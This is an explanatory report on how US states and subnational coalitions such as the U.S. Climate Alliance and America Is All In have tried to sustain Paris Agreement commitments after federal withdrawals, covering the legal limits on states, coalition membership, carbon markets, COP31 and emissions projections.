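# US states and subnational coalitions sustaining international commitments after federal withdrawal

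## What does a federal withdrawal end, and what can a state still do?

The president and Congress, not the states, conduct most US foreign relations. But when a president withdraws the country from an international agreement, states and cities sometimes promise to keep honoring it. Nearly all the experience with this comes from climate policy, because the United States has twice joined and twice left the Paris Agreement, the 2015 pact under which almost every country sets its own target for greenhouse gas emissions. The question of what states can do also arises for international commitments on AI safety, which California, home to several of the leading developers, might try to uphold if the federal government would not.

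How much a state can keep depends on what the withdrawal ends, and that goes back to how the country joined.

### Joining with the Senate in 1992 and without it in 2016

The Paris Agreement was made under an older treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which obliges its members to count their emissions, draw up national programs and meet regularly to review them. President George H.W. Bush signed the convention in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992 and sent it to the Senate, because the Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. The senators approved it on October 7 in a standing vote. The U.S. Senate's *Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992), the record of the debate, contains no tally, so the 92–0 count given in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American exit must come from another source. Six days after the vote, the United States became the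 first industrialized nation to ratify the convention, as Bush (1992) noted in his *Statement on Signing the Instrument of Ratification*.

Senators consented to the convention on the understanding that a president could not interpret it as committing the country to binding emissions targets without a new Senate vote. Mitch McConnell of Kentucky told the chamber that the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee had publicly assured him of this, and the committee included it in its report. A president who wanted a new climate agreement without going back to the Senate therefore had good reason to avoid a binding target.

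President Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement by executive agreement, which does not need the two-thirds Senate vote required for a treaty. More than 90 percent of the binding international agreements the United States concludes take this form, according to *Is the Paris Agreement on Climate Change a Legitimate Exercise* (Wirth, 2016). David Wirth, a former State Department lawyer, explains that each one must rest on an act of Congress, an existing treaty or the president's own constitutional powers, and he finds support for Paris in all three. The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, gave the government a means of cutting emissions at home, the 1992 convention already required emissions reports, and presidents can exchange information with foreign governments on their own authority.

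The negotiators worded the agreement carefully to fit this authority. They used "shall" for a legal duty and "should" for a statement of political intent, and the American delegation delayed the end of the Paris conference over which word belonged in a passage on rich countries' targets. Under the agreement, each party must submit a nationally determined contribution, the emissions target it sets for itself, every five years. It must also pursue domestic measures aimed at meeting that target and report on its progress, but missing the target does not break international law. The first American target, to cut emissions 26 to 28 percent below 2005 levels by 2025, was therefore a political commitment, meaning that its makers did not intend it to be legally binding.

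Obama signed the acceptance on August 29, 2016. At the time, there was a dispute over whether he could lawfully do so without the Senate's consent, according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research office.

### Why leaving was easy

If a president accepts an international agreement on his own authority, the next president can withdraw from it the same way. Wirth recognized this before the 2016 election, and added that a President Trump could drop the emissions target without even withdrawing, by announcing that the country had changed its mind. He blamed excessive caution for the lack of a binding target, which he thought existing law could have supported. He is probably right that a binding target would have been harder to abandon, but it would not have kept the country in the Paris Agreement, which has an exit clause that any party may use.

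Article 28 of the Paris Agreement sets the only real delays on withdrawal. A party must wait three years after the agreement takes effect for it, then give a year's notice. Most of the dates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* (2025) and from UN notices.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 7, 1992 | Senate approves the UN climate convention |
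| October 13, 1992 | Bush signs the ratification |
| September 3, 2016 | United States joins Paris |
| November 4, 2016 | Paris enters into force |
| June 1, 2017 | President Donald Trump announces the first exit |
| November 4, 2019 | United States gives formal notice |
| November 4, 2020 | First exit takes effect |
| January 20, 2021 | President Joe Biden signs a new acceptance |
| February 19, 2021 | United States is a party again |
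| January 20, 2025 | Trump orders the second exit |
| January 27, 2025 | United States gives formal notice |
| January 7, 2026 | Trump orders departure from the convention and 65 other bodies |
| January 27, 2026 | Second Paris exit takes effect |
| February 27, 2026 | United States gives notice of leaving the convention |
| February 27, 2027 | Convention exit is due to take effect |

The first exit took so long because of the three-year wait. Trump gave notice in 2019, on the first day Article 28 allowed, and the country was outside Paris for only 107 days. For nearly all of his first term, the states that promised to uphold Paris were doing so while the United States was still legally a party. By 2025 the three years had passed and only the one-year notice period remained, which Trump tried to skip. His executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Putting America First in International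 Environmental Agreements* (2025), treats the withdrawal as effective as soon as the UN received notice. The UN's notice, *United States of America* (2025), applied the full year.

Senate approval has not protected the UN climate convention much better. Trump's memorandum of January 7, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), covers 35 bodies outside the UN and 31 within it. The list includes the convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. The memorandum defined withdrawal from UN bodies as ceasing to take part or pay, so it was unclear for some weeks whether a formal exit would follow. A formal exit did follow, and the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) gives February 27, 2027 as the effective date. As of December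 2026, the United States is out of the Paris Agreement but still a party to the convention.

The Constitution sets out how the country enters treaties but not how it leaves them. In 1979, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether President Jimmy Carter needed the Senate's approval to end a defense treaty with Taiwan. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, describe a competing theory from Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, that leaving a treaty should require the same kind of approval as entering it. No court has adopted that theory. Nevitt and Patel expect the withdrawal from the climate treaty to stand because presidents have often left treaties on their own and judges are reluctant to intervene.

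Rejoining Paris could be quick, or very hard if it requires a new Senate vote. Only a party to the convention can join Paris, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first, which takes 90 days, and then Paris, which takes another 30. Sue Biniaz, a key legal architect of Paris, and the law professor Jean Galbraith argue in Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* that the Senate's 1992 approval still stands, so a president could rejoin the convention without a new vote. Michael Gerrard of Columbia Law School told Carbon Brief that nobody has tested this theory in court. Joanna Depledge, a historian of the negotiations at Cambridge, thinks the country would need a new Senate vote and so sees no way back. If she is right, states that promised to sustain the commitments until the next election would have to do so for much longer.

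### What stops and what continues

A country that leaves Paris can attend meetings of the parties only as an observer, without a vote. Its national target lapses, as does its duty to report progress under Paris. The Biden administration submitted the latest American target, which was to cut emissions 61 to 66 percent below 2005 levels by 2035. The convention separately requires the United States to file an emissions inventory until February 2027, but the country filed none in 2025.

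Much of this had stopped in practice before it ended legally. In 2025 the government sent no delegation to the climate talks and stopped paying the convention's secretariat, which relies on the US for about 22 percent of its core budget. It also canceled $4 billion in pledges to the Green Climate Fund, which pays for projects in poorer countries. Some of these gaps are easier to fill than others. Michael Bloomberg and other philanthropists have promised to cover the secretariat's shortfall. Researchers outside government can estimate carbon dioxide emissions from energy use fairly well, Robbie Andrew of the Norwegian climate institute CICERO told Carbon Brief, but only while federal energy data remain available. Emissions from farming and land use, and emissions of other greenhouse gases, are far harder to estimate.

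Knox, Bodansky and Rajamani (2025) point out in *The Trump Administration Steps Back from International Environmental Cooperation* that customary international law, the unwritten rules that apply to every country, still binds the United States after withdrawal. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that those rules require countries to prevent climate harm and to cooperate. A country outside the treaties may in some cases meet these duties by cooperating much as a member would. If it does not, it bears the full burden of showing that its policies comply. These duties fall on the nation, and a state's good conduct could at most help the nation's case.

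A withdrawal changes little inside the country. Trump's 2025 order assigns tasks to the ambassador to the UN, cabinet secretaries and agency heads, and his 2026 memorandum is addressed to executive departments and agencies. Neither requires anything of governors or legislatures. A state's clean-electricity law, transit budget, rules for buying vehicles and power-plant permits keep the same force after a withdrawal because none of them drew its authority from the Paris Agreement.

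Withdrawing from the Paris Agreement is separate from changing federal domestic policy. The administration has also repealed the "endangerment finding", the 2009 determination that gave the Environmental Protection Agency legal authority to regulate greenhouse gases. That repeal could affect emissions directly, and it did not require leaving the agreement. The Congressional Research Service reports that researchers disagree on whether withdrawal by itself would raise American emissions at all.

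### Copying, cooperating and speaking

States and cities cannot be parties to the Paris Agreement, as Murthy (2020) writes in *The Constitutionality of State and Local "Norm Sustaining" Actions on Global Climate Change*. On the day the second US withdrawal took effect, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom acknowledged in *Weak Trump retreats from Paris Agreement as California leads climate action* (2026) that formally joining requires federal action, and said that states could still pursue the same goals through their own policies and partnerships. A governor who says a state is "keeping" Paris can mean only that the state is pursuing those goals in this way. The coalitions of states and cities that formed or grew after 2017 are based on that idea.

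A state can copy the content of the commitment into its own law by setting an emissions target, requiring cleaner power and cars, and paying for the change. State law can be stronger than the original commitment in one respect, because a legislature can make a target binding on agencies and companies, whereas the Paris Agreement never bound the United States to meet its target. But a state can take on only its own share of the commitment. California's laws don't regulate emissions in Texas, though the national target covered both states. A state also can't file its own contribution under the agreement, and no foreign government has a treaty right to its progress report.

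Results are hard to judge from official claims. Newsom's office says that California's emissions have fallen 21 percent since 2000 while its economy grew 81 percent. The American targets under Paris use 2005 as the baseline, so the emissions figure does not show whether the state is on track to meet them. It also does not separate the effect of state law from the effects of cheaper technology or federal rules.

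States also cooperate with foreign governments, usually through memorandums of understanding, which are written statements of intended cooperation that normally create no legal obligation. Some lead to practical help. Under a 2023 memorandum on wildfires, British Columbia sent incident managers to California's Palisades Fire in 2025, and California sent crews north that same year. California and Quebec have gone much further by linking their emissions-trading programs, so that each accepts the other's permits. States were active abroad long before the Paris Agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Limits on States' Power over Foreign Affairs* (2022) describes state offices overseas, trade delegations, sanctions against foreign governments and pacts on subjects such as tourism.

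The third option is to speak abroad. At COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, the federal government was officially absent for the second year running. Moorhead (2026), in *COP31*, counted more than 120 elected officials from the United States who took part in the effort to make up for its absence. Volcovici (2026), in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, reported that governors and members of Congress packed venues and promised that the country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility". A minister from the Marshall Islands told reporters that state and local decisions could make a major difference. Volcovici thought the message was important for the morale of the other delegations, and its value seems to lie there, since only a future president can bring the country back into the agreement.

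Galbraith's *Two Faces of Foreign Affairs Federalism* calls this kind of direct engagement, through both the memoranda and the speeches, the "outer face" of the states' role in foreign affairs. Copying a target into state law looks like ordinary domestic government, even when a foreign agreement inspired it, and is treated differently under the Constitution.

### What the Constitution's text says

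Article I, Section 10 limits the promises a state can make to other governments. Its first clause forbids a state to enter any "Treaty, Alliance, or Confederation", and Congress cannot waive the ban. The third clause, known as the Compact Clause, allows a state to make an "Agreement or Compact" with another state or a foreign power if Congress consents.

The Constitution does not explain how a forbidden treaty differs from a permissible agreement. James Madison thought the section's terms too obvious to need much comment, but according to the Supreme Court, their meaning was lost within a generation. Lawyers still have no accepted way to tell the two apart. It is also unclear from the text whether a nonbinding memorandum counts as an "agreement". States rarely ask Congress for approval, according to the Congressional Research Service, so a great deal depends on how courts interpret that word.

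State laws that copy an international target are subject to a different provision, the Supremacy Clause, which makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties the supreme law of the land. These override conflicting state laws, which lawyers call preemption. An act of Congress can therefore override a state's climate law even if the state has signed no foreign agreement. A president's order to leave an international agreement is neither a statute nor a treaty, and the clause leaves unclear whether such an order can stop a state from adopting the agreement's policies at home.

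## Who formed the climate coalitions, and what did members promise?

The governors of New York, Washington and California launched the U.S. Climate Alliance on June 1, 2017, the day Trump announced the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. Connecticut, Massachusetts, Vermont, Rhode Island, Oregon and Hawaii joined a day later, according to *U.S. Climate Alliance*, a profile by the conservative watchdog InfluenceWatch. Only governors could join, so cities, companies and universities signed a separate declaration that month called "We Are Still In". A research project, America's Pledge, began tallying the climate efforts of all these groups. America Is All In replaced We Are Still In and America's Pledge in 2021.

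| Coalition | Started | Who takes part | Targets (cuts from 2005 levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Climate Alliance | June 2017 | Governors of states and territories | 26–28% by 2025, 50–52% by 2030, 61–66% by 2035, net zero by 2050 |
| We Are Still In | June 2017 | States, cities, tribes, businesses, universities and others | Support for the Paris goals, with no figure for each signer |
| America's Pledge | July 2017 | Researchers, with no members | None of its own |
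| America Is All In | February 2021 | The same range as We Are Still In | 50% by 2030, net zero by 2050 |

### The governors' alliance

*Pressing Forward* (2025), the U.S. Climate Alliance's annual report, lists four commitments that governors accept when they join. They promise to cut emissions, to speed up state and federal climate policy, to treat workers and disadvantaged communities fairly in doing so, and to report their progress to other countries. The Alliance took its percentage targets for emissions cuts from the national targets that Obama and Biden set under Paris. It added the 2035 figure after the 2024 election, to match the national target that the outgoing Biden administration had just set.

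These targets apply to the members' combined emissions and are not divided among the states, so one state can increase its emissions without breaking the commitment if another cuts by more. Even if members met these targets, the country would meet its national targets only if states outside the Alliance cut just as deeply. By 2023, the latest year with complete data, members had cut their combined emissions by 24 percent.

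The four commitments include no penalty for a member that falls short. An earlier version required even less of each state. Each member undertook to adopt policies "aiming to" reach the 2025 target, as the State of Maryland (2024) reported to its legislature, so a state could keep its commitment and still miss the target. The Alliance's commitments are all political, without even the legal duty to report that the Paris Agreement imposes.

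The Alliance does much of the reporting that its members promised to continue after the federal withdrawal. According to the U.S. Climate Alliance (2025), it publishes a yearly update on their emissions to meet the tracking commitment. The research firm Rhodium Group prepares the figures and has traditionally taken its historical data from the Environmental Protection Agency's national inventory, so the states' reporting depended on federal data. The agency failed to release the inventory in both 2025 and 2026. Rhodium Group's *Taking Stock 2026 Technical Appendix* (2026) describes a replacement that the University of Maryland built using the agency's earlier methods.

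The Alliance has its own staff, who were housed in its early years at the United Nations Foundation, a charity separate from the UN, according to the Climate Initiatives Platform's *United States Climate Alliance*. Members choose governors as co-chairs each year, and in May 2025 they picked Gavin Newsom of California and Tony Evers of Wisconsin (Governor of California, 2025). An executive committee of governors sets the coalition's direction.

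States that join the U.S. Climate Alliance get practical help. The Alliance's *Member Support* describes a fund for technical advice, grants that pay for state climate staff, and working groups where officials compare policies. Maryland reported receiving several grants in 2024. Six nonprofits support the states alongside the Alliance's staff, according to American Forests' *United States Climate Alliance*. American Forests is one of the six and advises on storing carbon in trees and soil. This help may matter more to a small environment department than the targets do, and it gives a governor a reason to stay even when the targets look out of reach.

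### The open declaration and what replaced it

"We Are Still In" required much less of those who joined. More than 1,200 mayors, governors, university presidents, business leaders and investors signed it in June 2017, declaring that they would keep supporting climate action to meet the Paris Agreement. The number of signers later grew to nearly 4,000. The organizers invited them to publish specific plans, but a signature was enough to join. The nonprofits that ran the campaign had no way to discipline a company or city that signed and then did nothing, apart from public embarrassment.

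Michael Bloomberg and Jerry Brown, then governor of California, started America's Pledge in July 2017 to measure what these promises would achieve. Bloomberg's foundation paid for the work. Researchers collected the policies of states, cities and businesses and estimated their combined effect on national emissions. The Climate Initiatives Platform describes the project as the measuring and coordinating arm of both the Alliance and "We Are Still In". The project had no members, so it could not hold anyone responsible for a shortfall it reported.

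America Is All In combined the declaration and the research project in February 2021, as the United States was rejoining the Paris Agreement. Its founders wanted states, cities and businesses to help a supportive administration reach its climate target. After the 2024 election, it returned to the earlier purpose of acting in place of the federal government. Newsom co-chairs it with Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois and Mayor Justin Bibb of Cleveland. Its weakness, like that of its predecessors, is that partners face no penalty for missing the shared goal.

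Its partners represent about two-thirds of the US population and three-quarters of the economy, according to the Governor of California's *As Trump abandons America’s allies, Governor Newsom rallies world leaders* (2026). If a city joins and its state does not, the city's residents still count toward the total, although the city usually doesn't control the power plants that supply them. The figures therefore show how widespread political support is, but not what share of national emissions the partners can control.

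### Membership changes with the governor

The Alliance had 24 members in March 2026, with about 55 percent of the US population and 60 percent of the economy. Maryland's 2024 list of 24 members includes two territories, Guam and Puerto Rico. Virginia joined in April 2026, which should bring the total to 25, although the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Spanberger Joins Bipartisan Climate Alliance on Earth Day* (2026) still gives 24. Virginia has 2 to 3 percent of the US population, so its joining changes the shares only slightly.

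Both new governors elected in November 2025 committed their states to membership in the U.S. Climate Alliance. New Jersey had belonged since 2018, but Governor Mikie Sherrill announced in March 2026 that she was joining, which the U.S. Climate Alliance (2026) said confirmed the state's continued membership. The new governors of Delaware, North Carolina and Washington had done the same in 2025. Governor Abigail Spanberger needed only a directive to bring Virginia in. The Governor of Virginia's *Executive Actions* lists it as an instruction to a cabinet secretary to join on the state's behalf.

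A governor can usually leave just as easily. Virginia left after a Republican governor succeeded a Democrat. So did Montana, Nevada in July 2023 and Louisiana in January 2024, according to Wikipedia's *United States Climate Alliance*. The Alliance calls itself bipartisan, and Massachusetts and Maryland joined under Republican governors, but by March 2026 Vermont was the only member state with a Republican governor. Now that Virginia has rejoined, Kansas and Kentucky are the only states with Democratic governors that are not members.

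The November 2026 elections have not yet changed the membership much. California, Colorado, Maine, Michigan, New Mexico and Wisconsin get new governors in January 2027 because the current ones reached their term limits or chose not to run again. Each new governor will have to decide whether to keep the state in the coalition. Newsom and Evers, the co-chairs chosen in 2025, are both leaving office.

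Maryland is an exception, because its legislature wrote membership into law. The statute required the governor to bring the state into the Alliance by July 2018, and a governor may withdraw only if the General Assembly passes a law approving it. The governor must also report to the legislature every year on the state's participation. The statute protects membership but not the policies that membership is supposed to encourage. In 2025 Maryland's lawmakers weakened several climate measures, and Inside Climate News' *Maryland’s Climate Ambitions in Question After Turbulent Legislative Session* (2025) reported that environmental leaders doubted the state could still meet its targets. Those targets are also law, and they go further than the Alliance's, requiring a 60 percent cut in emissions from 2006 levels by 2031.

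### A pledge with a statute behind it

California's cap-and-invest program, called cap-and-trade until 2025, is the best-known example of a climate promise backed by rules that companies must obey. It limits the total emissions of power companies, factories and fuel suppliers. The state issues a limited number of allowances, each good for one metric ton of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases, and reduces the number over time. It gives some away and auctions the rest, and much of the auction money pays for climate projects and relief on energy bills. Companies must hand over enough allowances to cover their emissions. A company that misses the deadline owes four allowances for each one it failed to hand over.

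This program predates the pledge. California's legislature passed the underlying law in 2006, nine years before the Paris Agreement, and companies have had to comply since 2013. In July 2017, weeks after Brown helped found the Alliance, lawmakers extended the program to 2030. In September 2025 they extended it again, to 2045, the year by which another California law requires the state to reach net zero. Newsom promoted this extension at the UN climate summit in November 2026. Brown and Newsom could therefore promise other governments something that California was already doing and that a later governor could not cancel alone.

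The legislature can still repeal the program or loosen the cap, and the board that runs it has considerable discretion over how many allowances to issue. But a company planning a refinery upgrade can expect to pay for its emissions for years to come, whoever is governor. None of the commitments on the Alliance's list gives the company a similar reason to cut emissions.

Pennsylvania relied on a weaker arrangement, an executive order. Governor Tom Wolf signed it in January 2019, setting targets to cut emissions 26 percent by 2025 and 80 percent by 2050. WHYY's *Pa. commits to Paris Agreement climate goals* reported that he brought the state into the Alliance that spring as its 24th member, citing the lack of federal leadership. Such an order can direct the governor's agencies, but it cannot raise a tax or bind the legislature, and the next governor can revoke it. Wolf ran into the limit on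 taxation when he tried to put a price on carbon.

### How Virginia and Pennsylvania reversed course

Both states tried to join the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market of eastern states. Its members require power plants to buy allowances for the carbon dioxide they emit at quarterly auctions.

Virginia joined the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's carbon market in 2021 under a law its legislature passed in 2020. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, began working to leave on his first day in office in January 2022. He could not get the law repealed, so he relied on the state's air board to cancel the regulation implementing it, and Virginia left at the end of 2023. A judge ruled in November 2024 that the board had no power to do this without the legislature. The state appealed and remained outside the market.

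Spanberger reversed the decision after taking office. In February 2026 she approved a budget measure directing the state to take every step needed to rejoin, and on April 13 she signed a separate bill requiring it to do so, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Governor Signs Law to Rejoin State Cap-and-Trade Pact* (2026). Her office said rejoining would fund flood protection and energy efficiency with hundreds of millions of dollars from the auctions. The earlier law did not stop a governor who was determined to leave the market, but it gave opponents of the withdrawal grounds to win in court. The new law again requires participation, though it has not yet been tested by a governor who opposes it.

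Pennsylvania never began trading allowances. In 2019 Wolf ordered his environment department to write a regulation for joining the market, because the Republican legislature would not pass a law. The regulation took effect in 2022, and a court suspended it within months. In November 2023 the court struck it down, ruling that the auctions amounted to a tax, which only the legislature could impose. Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, appealed, but in November 2025 he signed a bill repealing the regulation as part of a budget deal.

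It did not have to leave the Alliance, which had 24 members both before the repeal and the following March. This is probably the clearest evidence of how little membership requires. A state can abandon its main plan for cutting power-plant emissions and remain in good standing because the commitments are collective and do not name any policy that a member must keep. The governor's party explains who leaves the Alliance, but it does not explain this repeal, which a Democrat signed.

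### What the coalitions did at COP31

COP31 ran from November 9 to 20, 2026. America Is All In had a pavilion, and the Climate Registry, a nonprofit that helps organizations measure their emissions, hosted another called the "USA Climate Pavilion". The American officials who attended included about 18 Democratic members of Congress, according to *U.S. Democrats Attend COP31* (Luby, 2026). They hold federal office, but only the executive branch can negotiate for the country, and it sent nobody.

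Foreign governments dealt with Newsom directly. He met President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil and leaders from Portugal, Ethiopia and the Netherlands, and signed a memorandum of understanding with Portugal. The Dutch climate envoy, Jan Versteeg, joined him on stage at the America Is All In pavilion to discuss local action and international partnerships. This account comes from Newsom's office, which had an incentive to make the meetings sound important, but the meetings show that a national government will treat a large state as a useful partner even when the state cannot vote at the conference.

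Negotiators from countries that had relied on American diplomacy were more concerned about the United States' absence from the talks. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) reported that Yaw Bediako Osafo of Ghana, who leads a group of African countries in the talks, recalled that everyone used to listen when the United States spoke. Even Jess Gasper Jr., the Marshall Islands minister who spoke up for state and local action, said that his country looks to the United States for leadership, according to Volcovici.

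The warmest reactions may have had more to do with the midterm elections than with the coalitions. Democrats had won control of Congress the week before the summit opened, and Tina Stege, the Marshall Islands' lead negotiator, spoke of recent positive messages from the United States. Some delegates were already looking to the 2028 presidential election. John Kerry, Biden's former climate envoy, told Gelles and Friedman that other countries would welcome the United States back if it showed no arrogance and was ready to work.

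## Did the coalitions keep US emissions on the Paris path?

The coalitions did not keep US emissions on the Paris path. The first US target under the Paris Agreement was to cut emissions 26 to 28 percent below 2005 levels by 2025. *Taking Stock 2026*, Rhodium Group's annual projection of US emissions, puts the actual cut at about 17 percent (Kolus, King and colleagues 2026). *Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2025* estimates that emissions rose 2.4 percent that year, faster than the economy grew (Gaffney and King 2026). Most of the increase came from heating buildings in a cold winter and from generating electricity.

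States in the U.S. Climate Alliance cut their emissions more than other states did, but there is little evidence that the coalition itself caused the difference. Even much deeper cuts by members would have left the country short of its later targets.

### How members compare with other states

The members had cut their net emissions 24 percent by 2023, compared with 16 percent in the other states and territories and 19 percent in the country as a whole, according to the U.S. Climate Alliance (2025). Net emissions subtract the carbon absorbed by forests and soils. The figures come from the federal inventory, which the Environmental Protection Agency did not release in 2025. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, obtained it through a freedom-of-information request.

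The Alliance describes the 24 percent cut as within the margin of error of its 2025 target of 26 percent. That is fair, but the error could go either way. The U.S. Climate Alliance (2024) first reported a 19 percent cut for 2022, then raised the figure to 21 percent after the data and methods changed. That two-point revision is as large as the remaining gap to the target. If members' emissions stayed flat in 2024 and then rose at the national rate in 2025, they ended 2025 only about 22 percent below 2005 levels. Some members probably did better. California's emissions fell 3.9 percent in 2024, according to a release from Newsom's office carried by Newsroom America.

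Alliance members are much further from their later targets. The Alliance hired the consulting firm E3 to project members' emissions under existing state policies, with and without the federal rollbacks of 2025. With the rollbacks, E3 expects emissions to be 34 percent below 2005 levels in 2030, against a target of 50 to 52 percent, and 39 percent below in 2035, against a target of 61 to 66 percent. Without the rollbacks, the projected reductions are 39 percent and 48 percent, so members were on course to miss both targets by more than 10 points even with the earlier federal policies in place.

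### What the models project for 2035

America Is All In publishes a yearly assessment of what states, cities and businesses could achieve. The 2025 edition, *Pathways to 2035* (Zhao, Ordonez Olazabal et al., 2025), models three scenarios. Bloomberg Philanthropies funded the work, which was done at the University of Maryland. The team sorted states into three tiers for each part of the economy, mainly by their existing policies, because they thought it unrealistic to expect every state to match California's policies and pace. In the modeling, top-tier states adopt the most ambitious policies, such as clean-electricity standards, electric-vehicle rules and limits on methane leaks, while the others adopt weaker versions or move more slowly.

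| Projection | Assumptions | National cut from 2005 by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Existing federal and state policies | 35% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Leading states do much more, other states do somewhat more, and federal policy stays the same | 44% |
| Zhao and colleagues | All states adopt ambitious policies, and the federal government returns to climate policy after 2028 | 56% |
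| Kolus and colleagues | Existing policies, with a range of fuel prices, technology costs and economic growth | 28–36% |
| Target set by the Biden administration | | 61–66% |

None of the three scenarios reaches the target, not even the one in which state and federal governments both act. The Center for Global Sustainability's *Despite Recent Policy Changes, Report Finds Action by State and Local Governments* (2025) presented the study as evidence that state and local action could help keep the country in line with the Paris goals. Only the 56 percent scenario comes near the American target, and it depends on a new president and Congress restoring tax credits for renewable energy and regulations on cars and power plants. Because that scenario changes state and federal policy together, the study does not show how much of the 12-point improvement over the middle scenario comes from the states.

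The 44 percent scenario is a better guide to what states might do under a hostile federal government. Zhao and colleagues credit this result to the leading states in their summary, but their model also assumes that the other states adopt new policies more slowly, so the leading states alone would achieve less. They acknowledge that the leading states can't go much further because many have already adopted the strongest policies available. They see more potential in states that have done little so far, most of which have shown no interest in joining the coalitions.

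Rhodium's projections suggest that the Maryland figures are somewhat optimistic. Both groups assume that the main federal climate rules are gone, but Maryland's 35 percent for existing policies is near the top of Rhodium's range. If Rhodium's least favorable assumptions are right, the extra state policies in the middle scenario would probably bring the country closer to 37 percent than 44. Rhodium also assumes that American forests will keep absorbing a lot of carbon. Under a less optimistic assumption, its projected cut for 2040 falls from 27–41 percent to 21–35 percent.

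In Rhodium's projection, Kolus and colleagues include only policies that governments have adopted and can enforce. They leave out economy-wide targets, city commitments and corporate promises, so the Alliance's targets have no effect on the results. The projection does include California's and Washington's carbon markets and the clean-electricity standards in 27 states and the District of Columbia. Several of those states, such as Missouri and Ohio, are outside the Alliance.

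Federal policy has changed emissions forecasts much more than any state policy has. In 2024 Rhodium Group expected national emissions to fall 38 to 56 percent by 2035, and a year later it expected them to fall 26 to 35 percent, as Latitude Media reported. The federal rollbacks do not explain the whole change, because Rhodium had also raised its forecast of electricity demand from data centers. But *Taking Stock 2025* (Rhodium Group, 2025) described the policy shift as the most abrupt in recent memory, and nothing the states did that year came close to offsetting it.

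### The arithmetic of a partial coalition

If a group of states produces a share *s* of the country's emissions and cuts its own emissions by a fraction *c*, national emissions fall by a fraction *s* × *c*, assuming emissions elsewhere stay the same. Alliance members produce about 40 percent of US emissions, so if they cut theirs by 10 percent from today's level, the national total falls by 4 percent.

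That share is well below the members' 55 percent of the population, because they emit only a little over half as much per person as the rest of the country. This is to their credit, but it also means the emissions most in need of cutting are mostly in states that have not joined.

For cuts measured from 2005, *s* has to be the members' 2005 share of national emissions. According to E3 (2025), members emitted about 2,060 million metric tons in 2023. This was 24 percent below their 2005 level, so they must have emitted about 2,710 million tons in 2005, or 42 percent of the national total of 6,523 million.

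Leakage can reduce the benefit further. It occurs when a policy in one state pushes an activity and its emissions into another. A power plant in Maryland must buy allowances for its carbon dioxide, but one in West Virginia doesn't have to, so a utility that can buy from either may choose the West Virginia plant because it is cheaper. Maryland's emissions then fall by more than the country's do. If a fraction *L* of the emissions cut by members reappears elsewhere, the national cut shrinks to *s* × *c* × (1 − *L*).

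The table below applies this to the Alliance, assuming the other states remain 16 percent below 2005 levels, as they were in 2023. The last column assumes that a quarter of any further cuts by members is lost to leakage. That rate is only an illustration, since leakage varies greatly by industry and policy.

| Members' cut from 2005 | National cut without leakage | National cut with 25% leakage |
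|---|---|---|
| 24% (reached in 2023) | 19% | 19% |
| 34% (projected for 2030) | 23% | 22% |
| 50% (2030 target) | 30% | 27% |
| 61% (2035 target) | 35% | 31% |
| 100% (net zero) | 51% | 43% |

Even if every member reached net zero by 2035 and there were no leakage, the country would fall 10 points short of its target for that year. The coalition can therefore keep the country on the Paris path only if other states also make deep cuts, whether through their own laws, cheaper technology or federal rules.

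A more realistic test is the package of additional policies that E3 modeled for the Alliance, which includes faster construction of clean power, incentives for electric vehicles, all-electric new buildings and tighter methane controls. Most of these policies already exist or are under development in at least one state. If all members adopted all of them, their emissions in 2035 would be 20 percent lower than E3 now projects, and about 51 percent below 2005 levels. That would more than offset the effect E3 expects the federal rollbacks to have in member states, but members would still reach their 2030 target five years late.

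The package would cut national emissions by about 330 million tons in 2035, or 5 percent of the 2005 total. That is substantial, but it would raise Rhodium's projected national cut only to about 33 to 41 percent. Rhodium's highest and lowest projections for 2035 differ by even more, over 500 million tons, entirely because of different assumptions about fuel prices, technology costs, gas exports and economic growth. A period of low natural gas prices could cancel out all the members' cuts from the package.

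Leakage is hard to see in a state's own accounts. If the accounts count only emissions from the state's own plants, a state that closes a coal plant and imports coal power from its neighbor appears to have cut its emissions. Kolus and colleagues therefore estimate each state's power emissions both by where plants generate the electricity and by where customers use it. If a state's emissions fall on the first measure but not on the second, it has probably moved them elsewhere.

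State policies can also reduce emissions in other states. Zhao and colleagues argue that clean-electricity standards in leading states have encouraged cleaner power in neighboring ones, and that clean-car rules and building codes could have similar effects. Other states may copy a policy once they see it work. If these effects are larger than the leakage, the simple formula understates what the coalition achieves.

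### How much did the coalitions cause?

If Alliance members had cut their emissions by only 16 percent, as the other states did, national emissions in 2023 would have been 16 percent below 2005 levels instead of 19 percent. Together, the differences between members and other states, including their laws, industries, population growth and politics, therefore account for about three percentage points of the national cut. The Alliance caused at most part of that three-point difference, unless it also reduced emissions in states that never joined.

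The Alliance probably accounts for only a small part of its members' faster emissions cuts. The comparison starts in 2005 and the Alliance began in 2017, so 12 of the 18 years had already passed. Members also had lower emissions per person well before 2017, since they produced only about 42 percent of the national total in 2005. Governors who joined tended to lead states where voters supported climate policy and where coal and heavy industry had less influence. Those states would probably have cut their emissions faster than the others even without the Alliance.

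Joining the Alliance doesn't guarantee larger emissions cuts. Colorado is a member, but its emissions had fallen only about 16 percent from 2005 levels by 2023, according to Westword. That is the same as the average for states outside the coalition.

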